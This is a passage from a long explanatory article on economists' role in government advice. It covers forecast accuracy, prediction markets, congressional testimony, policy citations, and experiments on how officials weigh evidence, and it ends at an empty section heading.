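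Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the gap was "cheap talk", meaning that people gave answers they didn't believe because they weren't paid to be accurate. Some may instead have thought harder once money was at stake. Either way, payment would probably change professional forecasts much less, because forecasters' jobs and reputations already depend partly on accuracy, though they also depend on publicity. The February 2023 draft by Kay and colleagues cites research showing that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. If a ministry published its advisers' scores, it would at least make bold forecasts that turned out wrong more embarrassing.

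Scoring forecasts can also show whether a sincere prior is mistaken, but only slowly. Suppose a forecaster predicts 0.4 points too much growth under Republican presidents and typically misses by about 2 points for other reasons. The average error over n independent quarters is uncertain by 2/√n points. The bias is twice that uncertainty, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is 100. That takes 25 years of Republican presidents, or about 50 years if the parties share power equally. Adding more forecasters doesn't shorten the wait much, because they are all scored against the same growth figures.

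A ministry can check an economist's judgement faster on questions with many separate outcomes. If an economist predicts the effects of 100 local training schemes, the ministry may find out within a few years whether the predictions are consistently too optimistic. It will learn less from those predictions about how far to trust the same economist on national tax policy, since Kozlowski and Van Gunten's results suggest that ideology affects confidence on some subjects and not others.

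### Joint studies, blind analysis and prediction markets

Economists who disagree can also design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics, promoted such "adversarial collaborations" and took part in one about money and happiness. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income passed about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. The original survey was good at detecting misery but poor at telling fairly happy people from very happy ones.

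A joint study can show whether a dispute comes from methods or from priors. Two economists who disagree about taxing the rich could choose a past tax change, agree on the data and the calculations, write down what each expects to find, and then produce a single estimate. If they still expect very different results from the next tax change, they differ in their priors or in how far they think one case applies to another. Joint studies can't expose a mistake that both sides share, and they require opponents who are willing to work together.

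Blind analysis deals with the narrower risk that researchers will keep adjusting their methods until the answer looks right. Particle physicists often add a secret number to their data and remove it only after settling every technical choice. Economists could similarly hide which regions had a high minimum wage. They can also commit to a method before the data exist, as David Neumark did in a 2001 study of American minimum wage rises.

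Blinding would have been useful in the immigration experiment that Borjas and Breznau reanalysed, where they suspected that teams' politics had influenced their technical choices. If teams with different politics still got different results when blinded, they could not have been choosing methods to reach an answer they had already seen. But an experienced economist often knows in advance which methods tend to produce small estimates, and can choose one without looking at the data.

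In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. Traders who let politics distort their forecasts lose money to those who don't, so they have a reason to be honest. The market price combines many people's knowledge, but it doesn't show why an economist disagrees with it.

Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should use prediction markets to choose policies. For example, people would bet on what unemployment will be if a stimulus passes and what it will be if it doesn't, and the market would cancel the bets on whichever option the government rejected. The difference between the two prices is supposed to show the policy's effect.

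That difference can be badly misleading. Suppose a stimulus always lowers unemployment by 1 point, and Congress passes one only in a severe recession. Without a stimulus, unemployment would be 10 per cent in a severe recession and 6 per cent in a mild one. If traders don't yet know which is coming, they should expect 9 per cent unemployment if the stimulus passes and 6 per cent if it doesn't. The prices would make a helpful policy seem to add 3 points to unemployment. A government could avoid this by deciding at random, but none is likely to do that with a national stimulus.

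### Long-run effects and value judgements

All these methods work poorly for long-run effects. A trader who knows that a contract selling for 50 cents is worth 60 will make 20 per cent on average by holding it until it settles. If that takes 15 years, the return is only about 1.2 per cent a year, so the trader would usually do better with government bonds unless the market pays interest on the money. Scoring an adviser's 15-year predictions takes even longer than the half-century needed for quarterly ones. Joint studies and blind analysis can only use existing data.

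In October 2017 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers predicted that cutting the main corporate tax rate from 35 to 20 per cent would eventually raise average household income by at least $4,000 a year. Congress cut the rate to 21 per cent. In 2024 Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated the long-run wage gain at about $750 a year per worker. Even a household with two workers would gain well under half of what the council predicted. But the later estimate also relies on a model, which uses a few years of data on companies' investment to project wages far into the future. An economist who expected a large gain can argue that the model is wrong, and it may take decades to collect the data needed to check. The errors that Kay and colleagues found in forecasts two quarters ahead don't resolve this dispute either, because a tax cut could disappoint in its first year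 and still raise growth over twenty years.

Economists who agree on a policy's effects can still disagree about whether to adopt it, because their values differ. Suppose two economists agree that a higher minimum wage would give a million workers an extra $1,000 a year each and put 20,000 others, who earned $20,000 a year, out of work. Leaving aside employers and customers, the gain is $1 billion a year and the loss is $400 million. One economist counts every dollar equally and supports the rise. The other thinks a dollar lost along with a job should count three times as much, which raises the loss to $1.2 billion, and opposes it. Because their forecasts are the same, the minister could not use a score, experiment or market to decide which of them to follow.

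## How often governments hear economists and other scientists

Governments rarely check how accurate economists' past predictions were before asking for their advice. Most have permanent posts for economists, who comment on policies such as tax cuts and minimum wages. Natural scientists also have posts, mostly in other parts of government.

### Posts for economists and natural scientists

The American Council of Economic Advisers has three members and a small staff, many of them on leave from universities. They brief the president, who doesn't have to follow their advice. The council's chair in 2025, Stephen Miran, took leave that September to join the board of the Federal Reserve, where he had a vote on interest rates.

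Economists have the most direct power at central banks, whose committees set interest rates instead of just recommending them. The law doesn't reserve the top jobs for economists. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2026, and his successor, Kevin Warsh, both trained as lawyers. Both have relied on hundreds of staff economists.

Budget offices have less formal power but can still obstruct a policy. The Congressional Budget Office has no vote and makes no recommendations, but senators can use its estimate of a bill's cost to raise procedural objections. Politicians sometimes get round this, as when Senate Republicans in 2025 adopted a method under which extending expiring tax cuts counted as costing nothing. In Britain, the Treasury has used the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts as its official ones since 2010. The office's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December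 2025 after it accidentally released its analysis of the Budget early.

Britain has had a chief scientific adviser for the whole government since 1964, and most departments now have one too. The American president has an Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its director since 2025, Michael Kratsios, studied politics and worked in technology investing. Like the Council of Economic Advisers, these advisers can't make policy. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but kept the Congressional Budget Office.

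Scientists in regulatory agencies are closer to the decisions. The Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines Americans can buy, and the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on pollution. But political appointees run these agencies and can overrule the scientists or dismiss them. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. A month later the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its research office. Economists' jobs aren't safe either. In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the economist who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. He also tried to remove another economist, Lisa Cook, from the Federal Reserve's board.

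### Who testifies before Congress

Committees of Congress hold hearings, with invited witnesses, to examine bills and problems. *Social scientists’ testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016* (Maher, Seguin and colleagues, 2020) reports 15,506 testimonies by 5,457 anthropologists, economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in the witness lists of 91,809 hearings.

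Economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. Psychologists appeared about as often as sociologists, and anthropologists less often. These ratios imply that economists gave about two-thirds of the testimony, or slightly more.

Their lead extended beyond economic subjects. The Joint Economic Committee called economists 1,617 times and the banking committees called them 1,148 times, but the judiciary committees, which deal with crime and the courts, also called them 611 times. The judiciary committees called sociologists only 138 times, although no other committees called sociologists more often.

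The search probably favoured economists a little. Maher and colleagues searched for job titles and for well-known scholars with Wikipedia pages, of whom 1,853 were economists and 656 were sociologists. They then checked witnesses from six government bodies that all employ many economists, including the Council of Economic Advisers, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve Board. These bodies supplied 1,687 testimonies. If all of these were subtracted from the economists' total, economists would still account for at least 60 per cent of the remaining testimonies.

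But all the social scientists together gave only 1.8 per cent of the 879,960 testimonies to Congress in the period, so economists gave a little over 1 per cent. The other witnesses included local politicians, police officers, business people and religious groups. Maher and colleagues didn't count the physicists, doctors and engineers who testified, and natural scientists may well have testified more often than economists.

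Many of the economists also spoke for an employer, as a bank's chief economist would. Some came from universities, but others represented companies, trade unions or government agencies, and a growing number came from think tanks. Think tanks supplied 1,884 testimonies across all five disciplines.

### Research cited in policy documents

Citations in policy documents allow a comparison between economists and natural scientists. Overton, a commercial database, collects reports from governments, think tanks and international organisations, and records which research they cite. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) used it in *Science cited in policy documents* to look up 18 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019, and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9 per cent of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

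| Field | Papers with at least one policy citation | Policy citations | Share of policy citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% | 606,676 | 38% |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0% | 277,275 | 17% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7% | 639,531 | 40% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% | 28,816 | 2% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6% | 41,957 | 3% |

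A paper in the social sciences or humanities was about twice as likely to be cited in a policy document as a medical paper, and 20 times as likely as one in physics or engineering. But medical researchers publish over four times as many papers as social scientists and humanities scholars, so their work received slightly more of these citations in total.

The first row of the table groups economists with historians and literary scholars. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, found that most of this group's policy citations went to journals in economics and in a broad category called social sciences. (Adie works for Overton.) So the share of economics papers with a policy citation is probably well above 12 per cent, though neither study gives that figure.

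A building code can depend on a century of research into materials without citing any of it, so the low figure for physics doesn't mean that governments ignore the field. Economists also write about taxes, wages and trade, which many policy documents cover and few physicists study.

Most policy documents cite no research. In Szomszor and Adie's data, 12 per cent of the files cited any, and 4 per cent of the files contained 89 per cent of the references. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that 7.7 per cent of documents have scholarly references and that the Overton database covers some regions, languages and topics poorly. Overton keeps adding documents and the mix changes, so the lower figure doesn't show that officials have lost interest in research. Among documents from Congress and American think tanks, the share citing research rose from under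 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020.

### What each party cites

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from left- and right-leaning American think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

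Which committees each party controls doesn't fully explain the difference, because when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited research an average of 196 more times over the next two years. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found no sign that Republicans were relying instead on other kinds of expert, such as witnesses from outside academia.

Trust probably explains part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and judges. They found that 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Only 10 per cent of Republicans trusted scientists completely. Scientists may also give Democrats more to cite, since most scientists lean left and may choose subjects that interest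 Democrats.

The parties also cite different research on the same question. Furnas and colleagues describe two reports on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The reports cite 62 papers between them, but share only one. The Urban Institute cites research on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cites almost only research on employment. Both think tanks could be describing their evidence accurately, but a legislator needs to know both who gains from a higher minimum wage and who might lose a job, and would learn only one of these from either report.

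Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that papers cited by both sides made up 6.7 per cent of the total. To estimate the share expected by chance, they shuffled the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations the same. This gave 14.1 per cent, which is low because many papers have only one or two citations.

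Papers cited by both sides were most common in research on markets, taxation, public finance and the cost of health care, and rare in research on climate, inequality, race and gender. Economics has many such papers partly because policy documents cite so much of it. Both sides cited the same economics papers only about half as often as chance would predict, which is almost exactly the rate for research as a whole. In computer science and the humanities, the rate was 20 to 25 per cent of what chance would predict. Economists' work therefore seems no more likely than average to be cited by both sides, given how often it is cited.

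The true overlap may be even smaller. The researchers assign each committee document to the party that controls the chamber, but the document may include statements from witnesses the other party invited. If a Democrat's witness cites a paper in a Republican-run hearing, it counts as a Republican citation. Furnas and Wang also acknowledge that the two parties may draw opposite conclusions from the same paper.

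Papers that both sides cited were usually older and far more prominent among academics than papers that only one side cited. This could be because politicians of both parties accept a finding once the evidence has built up, or because famous papers are easier to find.

### Norwegian commissions

Economists' presence has grown outside the United States too. Norwegian governments often appoint a temporary commission to study a problem before proposing a law. Civil servants, unions and employers have traditionally filled most of the seats, which makes it hard for academics to increase their share. Christensen (2018), in *Economic knowledge and the scientization of policy advice*, examined all 80 commissions on economic policy appointed from 1967 to 2013.

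Academic economists made up fewer than one in ten commission members in the 1970s and 1980s, but about one in five by the 1990s. Civil servants fell from nearly half of the members to less than 30 per cent in the 2000s. The share of academic economists rose more among chairs, from little more than one in ten before 1990 to almost half afterwards.

The commissions' reports also became more like academic papers. Many early ones cited nothing. Commissions appointed after 2000 cited international academic research about 20 times per 100 pages, five times as often as those of the 1970s. They cited the *American Economic Review* more than any other economics journal. Ministers might want to ask how well such research applies to Norway, since a policy's effects can vary a lot from place to place.

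Christensen tried to find out whether the governments wanted the economists' knowledge or their prestige. Commissions with more academic economists among their ordinary members cited more research from international economics journals, but having an academic economist as chair made no clear difference. Christensen suggests that governments may have chosen professors as chairs partly to make a policy look objective. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only 80 commissions, the estimates can't rule out that having an academic economist as chair nearly doubled citations, and a chair can also shape a report in ways that don't appear in its references.

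The study covers only commissions on economic policy, where economists are an obvious choice as members. It doesn't show whether economists also gained a larger role in health or environmental policy, or whether other scientists gained as much in those areas.

### Whether the advice changes anything

The economist Bruno Frey complained that his colleagues point to economists in high office as proof of the profession's influence. In *How influential is economics?* (2006), he argues that advice and appointments are only inputs, because advice may not affect policy, and a policy that follows the advice may not affect the economy.

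Frey thinks it is close to hopeless to look for economists' effect on the economy by comparing countries or periods with many economists in government to those with few. His reason is that governments often turn to economists when things are going badly. If finance ministries hire economists during recessions, the comparison will make it look as if economists cause recessions. Robert Barro once jokingly compared how often other academics cited each chair of the Council of Economic Advisers with how the economy did at the time. He found no relationship, though one would have meant little anyway.

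Economists' pay is no better as a measure of their influence. In a well-functioning market, employers would pay more for people whose advice is useful. The real incomes of American economists with doctorates fell by 4.6 per cent between 1987 and 1995, which might suggest that their influence was shrinking. But university pay often follows administrative rules, and much of the demand for economists has nothing to do with advising governments.

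Politics can also determine who gets heard. The committees that changed hands cited more research because Democrats now ran them. Maher and colleagues suggest that economists may testify so often because their arguments fit the way policymakers already think.

Counting appearances can also make economists look less influential than they are, because it misses the blunders they prevent, which some economists consider their main achievement. The sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman note that economists' tools, such as GDP and cost-benefit analysis, can also shape decisions in which no economist takes part.

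Szomszor and Adie tried to test directly whether policy citations reflect influence. They compared the citations with the policy effects that British researchers had reported to their funders. For individual projects, the correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.60 in economics. But researchers could report a citation in a policy document as an effect on policy, so the comparison is mostly between two measures of presence in policy documents.

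Frey recommended detailed studies of particular decisions instead. The few he found mostly concluded that economists had little influence, for example on the American tax reform of 1986 and the North American trade agreement. Such studies can show who said what to whom and whether a minister then changed course, but not what the minister would have done without the advice. Frey also accepted that their results are hard to generalise.

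To measure economists' influence, researchers need two groups of similar officials, only one of which has heard from economists. The most reliable way to create these groups is by lottery, and researchers have done this in experiments with Brazilian mayors. When officials have to wait their turn to hear from economists, comparing those who have heard with those still waiting sometimes works almost as well.

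### Federal judges who studied economics

From 1976 the American legal scholar Henry Manne ran a two-week economics course for federal judges at a beachside hotel. Companies and conservative foundations paid for much of it. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The course had more applicants than places for much of that time and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck.

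Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, used this to estimate the effect of the course by comparing judges who had just attended with colleagues on the same court who had attended earlier or would do so later. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so the two groups decided similar cases. The comparison leaves out judges who never attended, because they already differed from the attendees before the course.

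| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | up by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | up by about 16 percentage points |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | up by about 6 percentage points |
| Length of sentences | up by about 20 per cent |

These are large effects for two weeks of teaching. Judges have life tenure and strong views, and they are supposed to follow the law regardless of what economists say. Democratic presidents had appointed many of the judges who attended. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, praised the course for explaining statistical analysis.

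In most versions of the analysis, judges were already becoming more likely to vote against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so they may have signed up because their views were changing. The estimated effect on these votes also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The result on prison sentences is more reliable because there was no such trend beforehand, although the estimate for the length of sentences depends more on the method. In 2022 Ash and colleagues also reported that the judges became more lenient towards companies accused of breaking competition law, but their later version has only about 100 such cases and finds mixed results.

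The method can only detect effects in the first few years, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too. It also can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the rest of the experience. The organisers kept in touch with the judges afterwards and invited them to further events, and Republican-appointed judges became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. A history course with the same hotel and sponsors might also have changed some votes, but nobody has tested whether judges would respond as strongly to another discipline.

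This is still much better evidence of influence than any count of witnesses or citations, because it compares officials' decisions with an estimate of what they would have decided otherwise. Ash and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2026.

The study doesn't show that the judges made better decisions. Their use of statistical language didn't increase after the course and may have fallen, so they seem to have learned economists' concepts more than the methods economists use to test them. One of those concepts was that harsh punishment can deter crime even when few criminals are caught, which may be why the judges sent more people to prison. Later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does.

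## How officials weigh evidence and expert advice

The federal judges spent two weeks with economists, but most officials get a few pages or a short presentation, often on a subject they already have opinions about. Research changes what officials do only if it reaches them, they trust its source, it changes what they believe, and they act on the new belief. Researchers have run experiments with mayors, councillors and civil servants to find out which of these steps fail.

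### What a rational revision looks like

Researchers usually judge officials against the same prior-and-signal model that describes forecasters. Under this model, an official who reads a study should move their estimate part of the way towards its result, and further if the study is precise or they were unsure of their original estimate.

Suppose an official thinks free school meals raise enrolment by 6 percentage points, with a typical error of 2. A large study finds a gain of 2 points, with a typical error of 1. Squaring the errors gives variances of 4 and 1, so the study gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should now expect a gain of 2.8 points. If a small study had found the same gain with a typical error of 4, its weight would be 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the official should expect 5.2 points.

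The weight officials give a result should not depend on whether the news is good. If an official starts with an estimate of 6 and lowers it by 3.2 points after a result of 2, the official should raise it by 3.2 points after an equally precise result of 10. Officials can give less weight to a source they distrust by treating its results as less precise than they look. That is reasonable if the source has often been wrong, but not if the official just dislikes the conclusion.

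The decision to act also depends on costs. If school meals are worth paying for only when they raise enrolment by at least 4 points, the official should drop them after the large study and keep them after the small one. An unchanged policy is therefore weak evidence that an official ignored the research.

### Wanting the research and trusting its source

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on how much officials want to know what studies have found. The researchers recruited 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in Brazil in 2017 and 2018. They described programmes that help young children develop and gave each official 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They then offered to exchange tickets for the result of a trial of such a programme.

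The officials offered 45 tickets on average, which the researchers valued at about $36, and only 1 per cent offered nothing. Officials whose municipality had already run such a programme offered the most, presumably because the answer was most useful to them. Mayors who could not stand again offered about as much as those who could, so wanting to be re-elected doesn't seem to be the only reason for their interest. But the officials had been given the tickets, and a mayor might not spend the municipality's money as freely. The researchers also recruited people during conference breaks, and those who stopped may have been unusually interested in education or in the trip.

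Before bidding, the officials learned only where a trial had taken place and how many people it covered. The four trials covered 123 people in Michigan, 130 in Jamaica, 1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States. Officials offered about 9 per cent more for the two larger trials. They offered no more for the trials in Jamaica and Colombia than for the American ones, although the researchers had expected Brazilians to prefer evidence from other developing countries.

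Officials can give more weight to a local expert's recommendation than to a study's result. Eva Vivalt, Aidan Coville and Sampada KC asked officials at development-bank workshops to choose between hypothetical programmes. The officials would accept a 6.3-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert had recommended the programme. By comparison, the average effect of paying families to send their children to school is about 4.4 points, excluding extreme results, according to Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* A local expert may know things that a trial conducted elsewhere can't show, such as whether the schools have room for more pupils.

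These experiments show how officials treat research, much of it by economists, but none compared economists with other scientists. A researcher could make that comparison by randomly attributing the same finding to an economist, a doctor or an engineer. Hjort and colleagues list the credibility of different sources among the questions they leave open. Economists' frequent appearances at hearings don't show whether officials believe them more readily than other scientists, because a committee can invite witnesses without believing them.

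### How far beliefs move

Hjort and colleagues asked the Brazilian officials to predict what a childhood programme would do in their own municipality, before and after seeing a trial's result. On average, the officials gave about one-third of the weight to the trial and two-thirds to their earlier opinion, but individuals varied a lot. About 28 per cent didn't change their prediction, 15 per cent moved away from the result and 13 per cent overshot it. Part of this variation comes from rounding, since the officials could answer only in fairly large steps.

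The officials gave the larger trials more weight, but not nearly as much as they should have. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio of the weight on a study to the weight on the official's earlier opinion should rise in proportion to the sample. The Colombian trial was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. An official who gives the Jamaican trial a weight of 25 per cent should give the Colombian one 78 per cent, but at the officials' actual rate would give it only 38 per cent. The researchers can't tell whether officials trusted small trials too much or large ones too little.

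Vivalt and Coville measured officials' uncertainty as well as their best guesses. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a cash transfer or school meals programme, then did so again after seeing hypothetical new results.

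The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, though they knew less about the programmes. Their optimism may not have been a mistake, because their estimates as a group were spread much like the results of real studies of cash transfers. But each policymaker was too confident in their own estimate.

Vivalt and Coville chose at random whether the new results were better or worse than the person had expected. People gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. The difference shrank to 0.08, and could have been due to chance, when the researchers kept only people whose weights fell between 0 and 1. People also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. That finding is weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

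Vivalt and Coville calculate how these habits would affect someone who read six studies of cash transfers, a typical number for a topic in development economics. The person would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points instead of the 4.1 that the evidence justified, which is a small error. Overprecision is the larger problem, because the person would also think the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide when the range should be 3.2. Policymakers and researchers didn't differ clearly in either bias, though the study included so few policymakers that it could have missed a moderate difference.

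Hjort and colleagues found no evidence that officials in Brazil gave good news extra weight. Their best estimate of the extra weight was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way, so the difference from the other experiment's 0.17 could be due to chance. The larger trials had also found smaller effects, so the bad news tended to come from the better studies, which may have hidden a preference for good news. When the researchers looked at large and small trials separately, the estimates rose to 0.12 and 0.10, with even wider margins. The Brazilian results therefore don't rule out a modest preference of this kind. In both experiments, officials reacted too little to differences in the studies' precision.

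The way an adviser presents the precision of a result seems to affect how people value it. Vivalt and Coville asked online workers to bid tokens for study results of varying precision. A rational bidder would have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. The workers offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes, a slightly better gap but still far too small. They also offered more for a 99 per cent interval than for the equivalent 95 per cent interval, although both contain the same information. The workers were not officials, but a ministry could easily test whether its own staff make the same mistake.

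Officials are also surprisingly insensitive to the size of a programme's benefit. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked American government officials how much various programmes were worth. Other things equal, a programme with twice the impact should be worth about twice as much, but doubling the impact raised the officials' valuations by only about a quarter (an elasticity of 0.33). Toma and Bell then tested two aids. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted each programme's impact into an annual cost per outcome. Each aid raised the elasticity by about 0.20, so that doubling the impact raised valuations by about 44 per cent.

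### When the answer is political

The programmes in those experiments were not very controversial. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department, DfID, a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. Suppose that incomes of the poor rose in 220 of the 290 places that raised their minimum wage, and in 105 of the 125 places that didn't. Incomes rose in a smaller share of the places that raised the wage (76 per cent, against 84 per cent), but a reader who compared only 220 with 105 could conclude the opposite. Some staff saw a table like this about the minimum wage, while others saw the same numbers presented as results from a trial of a skin cream.

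Sixty-five per cent of those who saw the skin cream table read it correctly. Only 45 per cent did so when the table was about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. Staff who most wanted incomes to be equal were about 6 percentage points less likely than neutral staff to answer correctly when the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. Those who most favoured income differences were about 7 points less likely to answer correctly when the data showed that it helped the poor. Views on inequality made no difference to how people read the skin cream results.

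Politics probably explains only part of the 20-point drop, because even the most extreme views on inequality moved accuracy by only 6 or 7 points. The minimum wage problem was also harder to picture than the skin cream problem, because it described localities with mobile capital and natural barriers instead of patients with rashes. People with neutral views may have found it harder for that reason too.

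Staff with economics degrees were more accurate on both problems, but their accuracy fell by about as much as everyone else's when the subject was the minimum wage. Their training seems to have helped them read tables but not overcome whatever made the political problem harder. At a retreat for DfID economists, Banuri and colleagues had 81 people answer alone and then again in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12 per cent, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the problem twice.

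Discussion didn't help with a problem that has no right answer. Staff had to choose between a treatment that would certainly save 4,000 of 12,000 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The share choosing the gamble rose from 22 per cent when the options were described in terms of people saved to 65 per cent when the same options were described in terms of deaths. An adviser can therefore change a recommendation by choosing between two accurate descriptions of the same forecast.

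Elected politicians misread data in much the same way. In November 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take an online test, and 954 did. The councillors saw figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and were asked which did better. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures labelled "public" and "private", and some judged road maintenance firms instead of schools. With these labels, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the right answer suited their views on privatisation, compared with 38 to 61 per cent when it conflicted most with those views.

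Giving councillors more evidence didn't close the gap. In another test, they compared public and private rehabilitation centres using figures for one, three or five kinds of injury, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between councillors inclined to support it and those inclined to oppose it grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 with five. This was mostly because supporters were more accurate when they had more figures, while opponents' accuracy hardly changed. The gap also grew when the public centre did better, but that increase could have been due to chance. Ordinary Danes who took the same tests were about as biased as the councillors.

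According to Christensen and Moynihan, politicians also protect their views by playing down information that doesn't support them. In their experiments, asking politicians to justify their evaluations made them rely more on their political attitudes and less on the information.

Nathan Lee reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), a national survey of American local and state policymakers. Lee told them what experts had found on three policy debates, including some findings that Republicans would welcome and others that Democrats would. The policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the experts' findings, whether or not those findings suited their party.

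The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw figures, so they could settle on the first plausible reading that suited them. Lee's policymakers were told the conclusion, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. This suggests that advisers should state what the evidence shows before presenting it. Ministers also mostly receive conclusions, but the officials who write them have often started from a table, and Banuri and colleagues studied the sort of staff who do that job. A minister may therefore trust a clear summary by an official who misread the data in good faith.

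### From belief to action

Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one person's choice with a small amount of real money. Participants who saw results 1 point higher for cash transfers gave the transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less and put more into research. So people dislike uncertainty when they make decisions, even if they underestimate it.

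In 2016 Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what trials in several countries had found, including that such letters had raised payments in Peru by about 10 per cent. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

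About 32 per cent of municipalities in the uninvited group sent the letters. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. The invitation itself raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend. Officials' estimates of the letters' effect also moved closer to the research findings, even among tax staff who had not been at the conference.

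This is good evidence that the session influenced mayors, because they were invited at random. It's less clear what persuaded them. They may have responded to the trial results, to learning that the letters existed, or to a reminder that unpaid taxes matter. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation with no evidence might have worked as well. But the session had no effect on whether municipalities offered financial incentives for paying tax, so it didn't simply make mayors more eager to collect taxes by any means.

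American cities had stronger reasons to act, but mostly didn't. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos traced 73 trials that 30 cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that redesigns government letters and emails. For example, a city might test a simpler notice about traffic fines and count how many people paid. City staff helped design each trial, cleared any legal objections beforehand and received a short report on the results. The cities later adopted a tested message from 27 per cent of the trials.

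| Type of trial | Share of trials adopted |
|---|---|
| New message did worse than the old approach | 25% |
| Did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| Did significantly better | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact person had left | 19% |
| Contact person still there | 33% |
| City had not sent such a message before | 12% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% |

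The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, but with only 73 trials, even the gap between 17 and 38 per cent could be due to chance. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city already had a letter to change. Cities that had one only needed to replace the wording, while the others had to arrange a new mailing after the trial ended and usually didn't.

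Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the pattern was the same for emails, which are almost free to send. The staff hadn't forgotten or misunderstood the results either. Of 15 contacts who said they remembered a trial's result, 14 had it right. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful messages, they chose getting leaders to make it a priority and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement that adopting every successful message would have brought.

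Academics and behavioural specialists came close on the overall adoption rate, predicting 32 per cent. But they expected existing letters to make a difference of only 11 percentage points, and the actual difference was 55.

The Brazilian and American results measure different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had heard the research with mayors who hadn't, so their 10-point difference measures the effect of hearing it. The 27 per cent is the share of trials that led a city to adopt a tested message. Every city had heard its results, so the figure doesn't show how many messages the cities would have adopted without them. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found, in line with the American results, that the session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message.

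### From mayors to ministers

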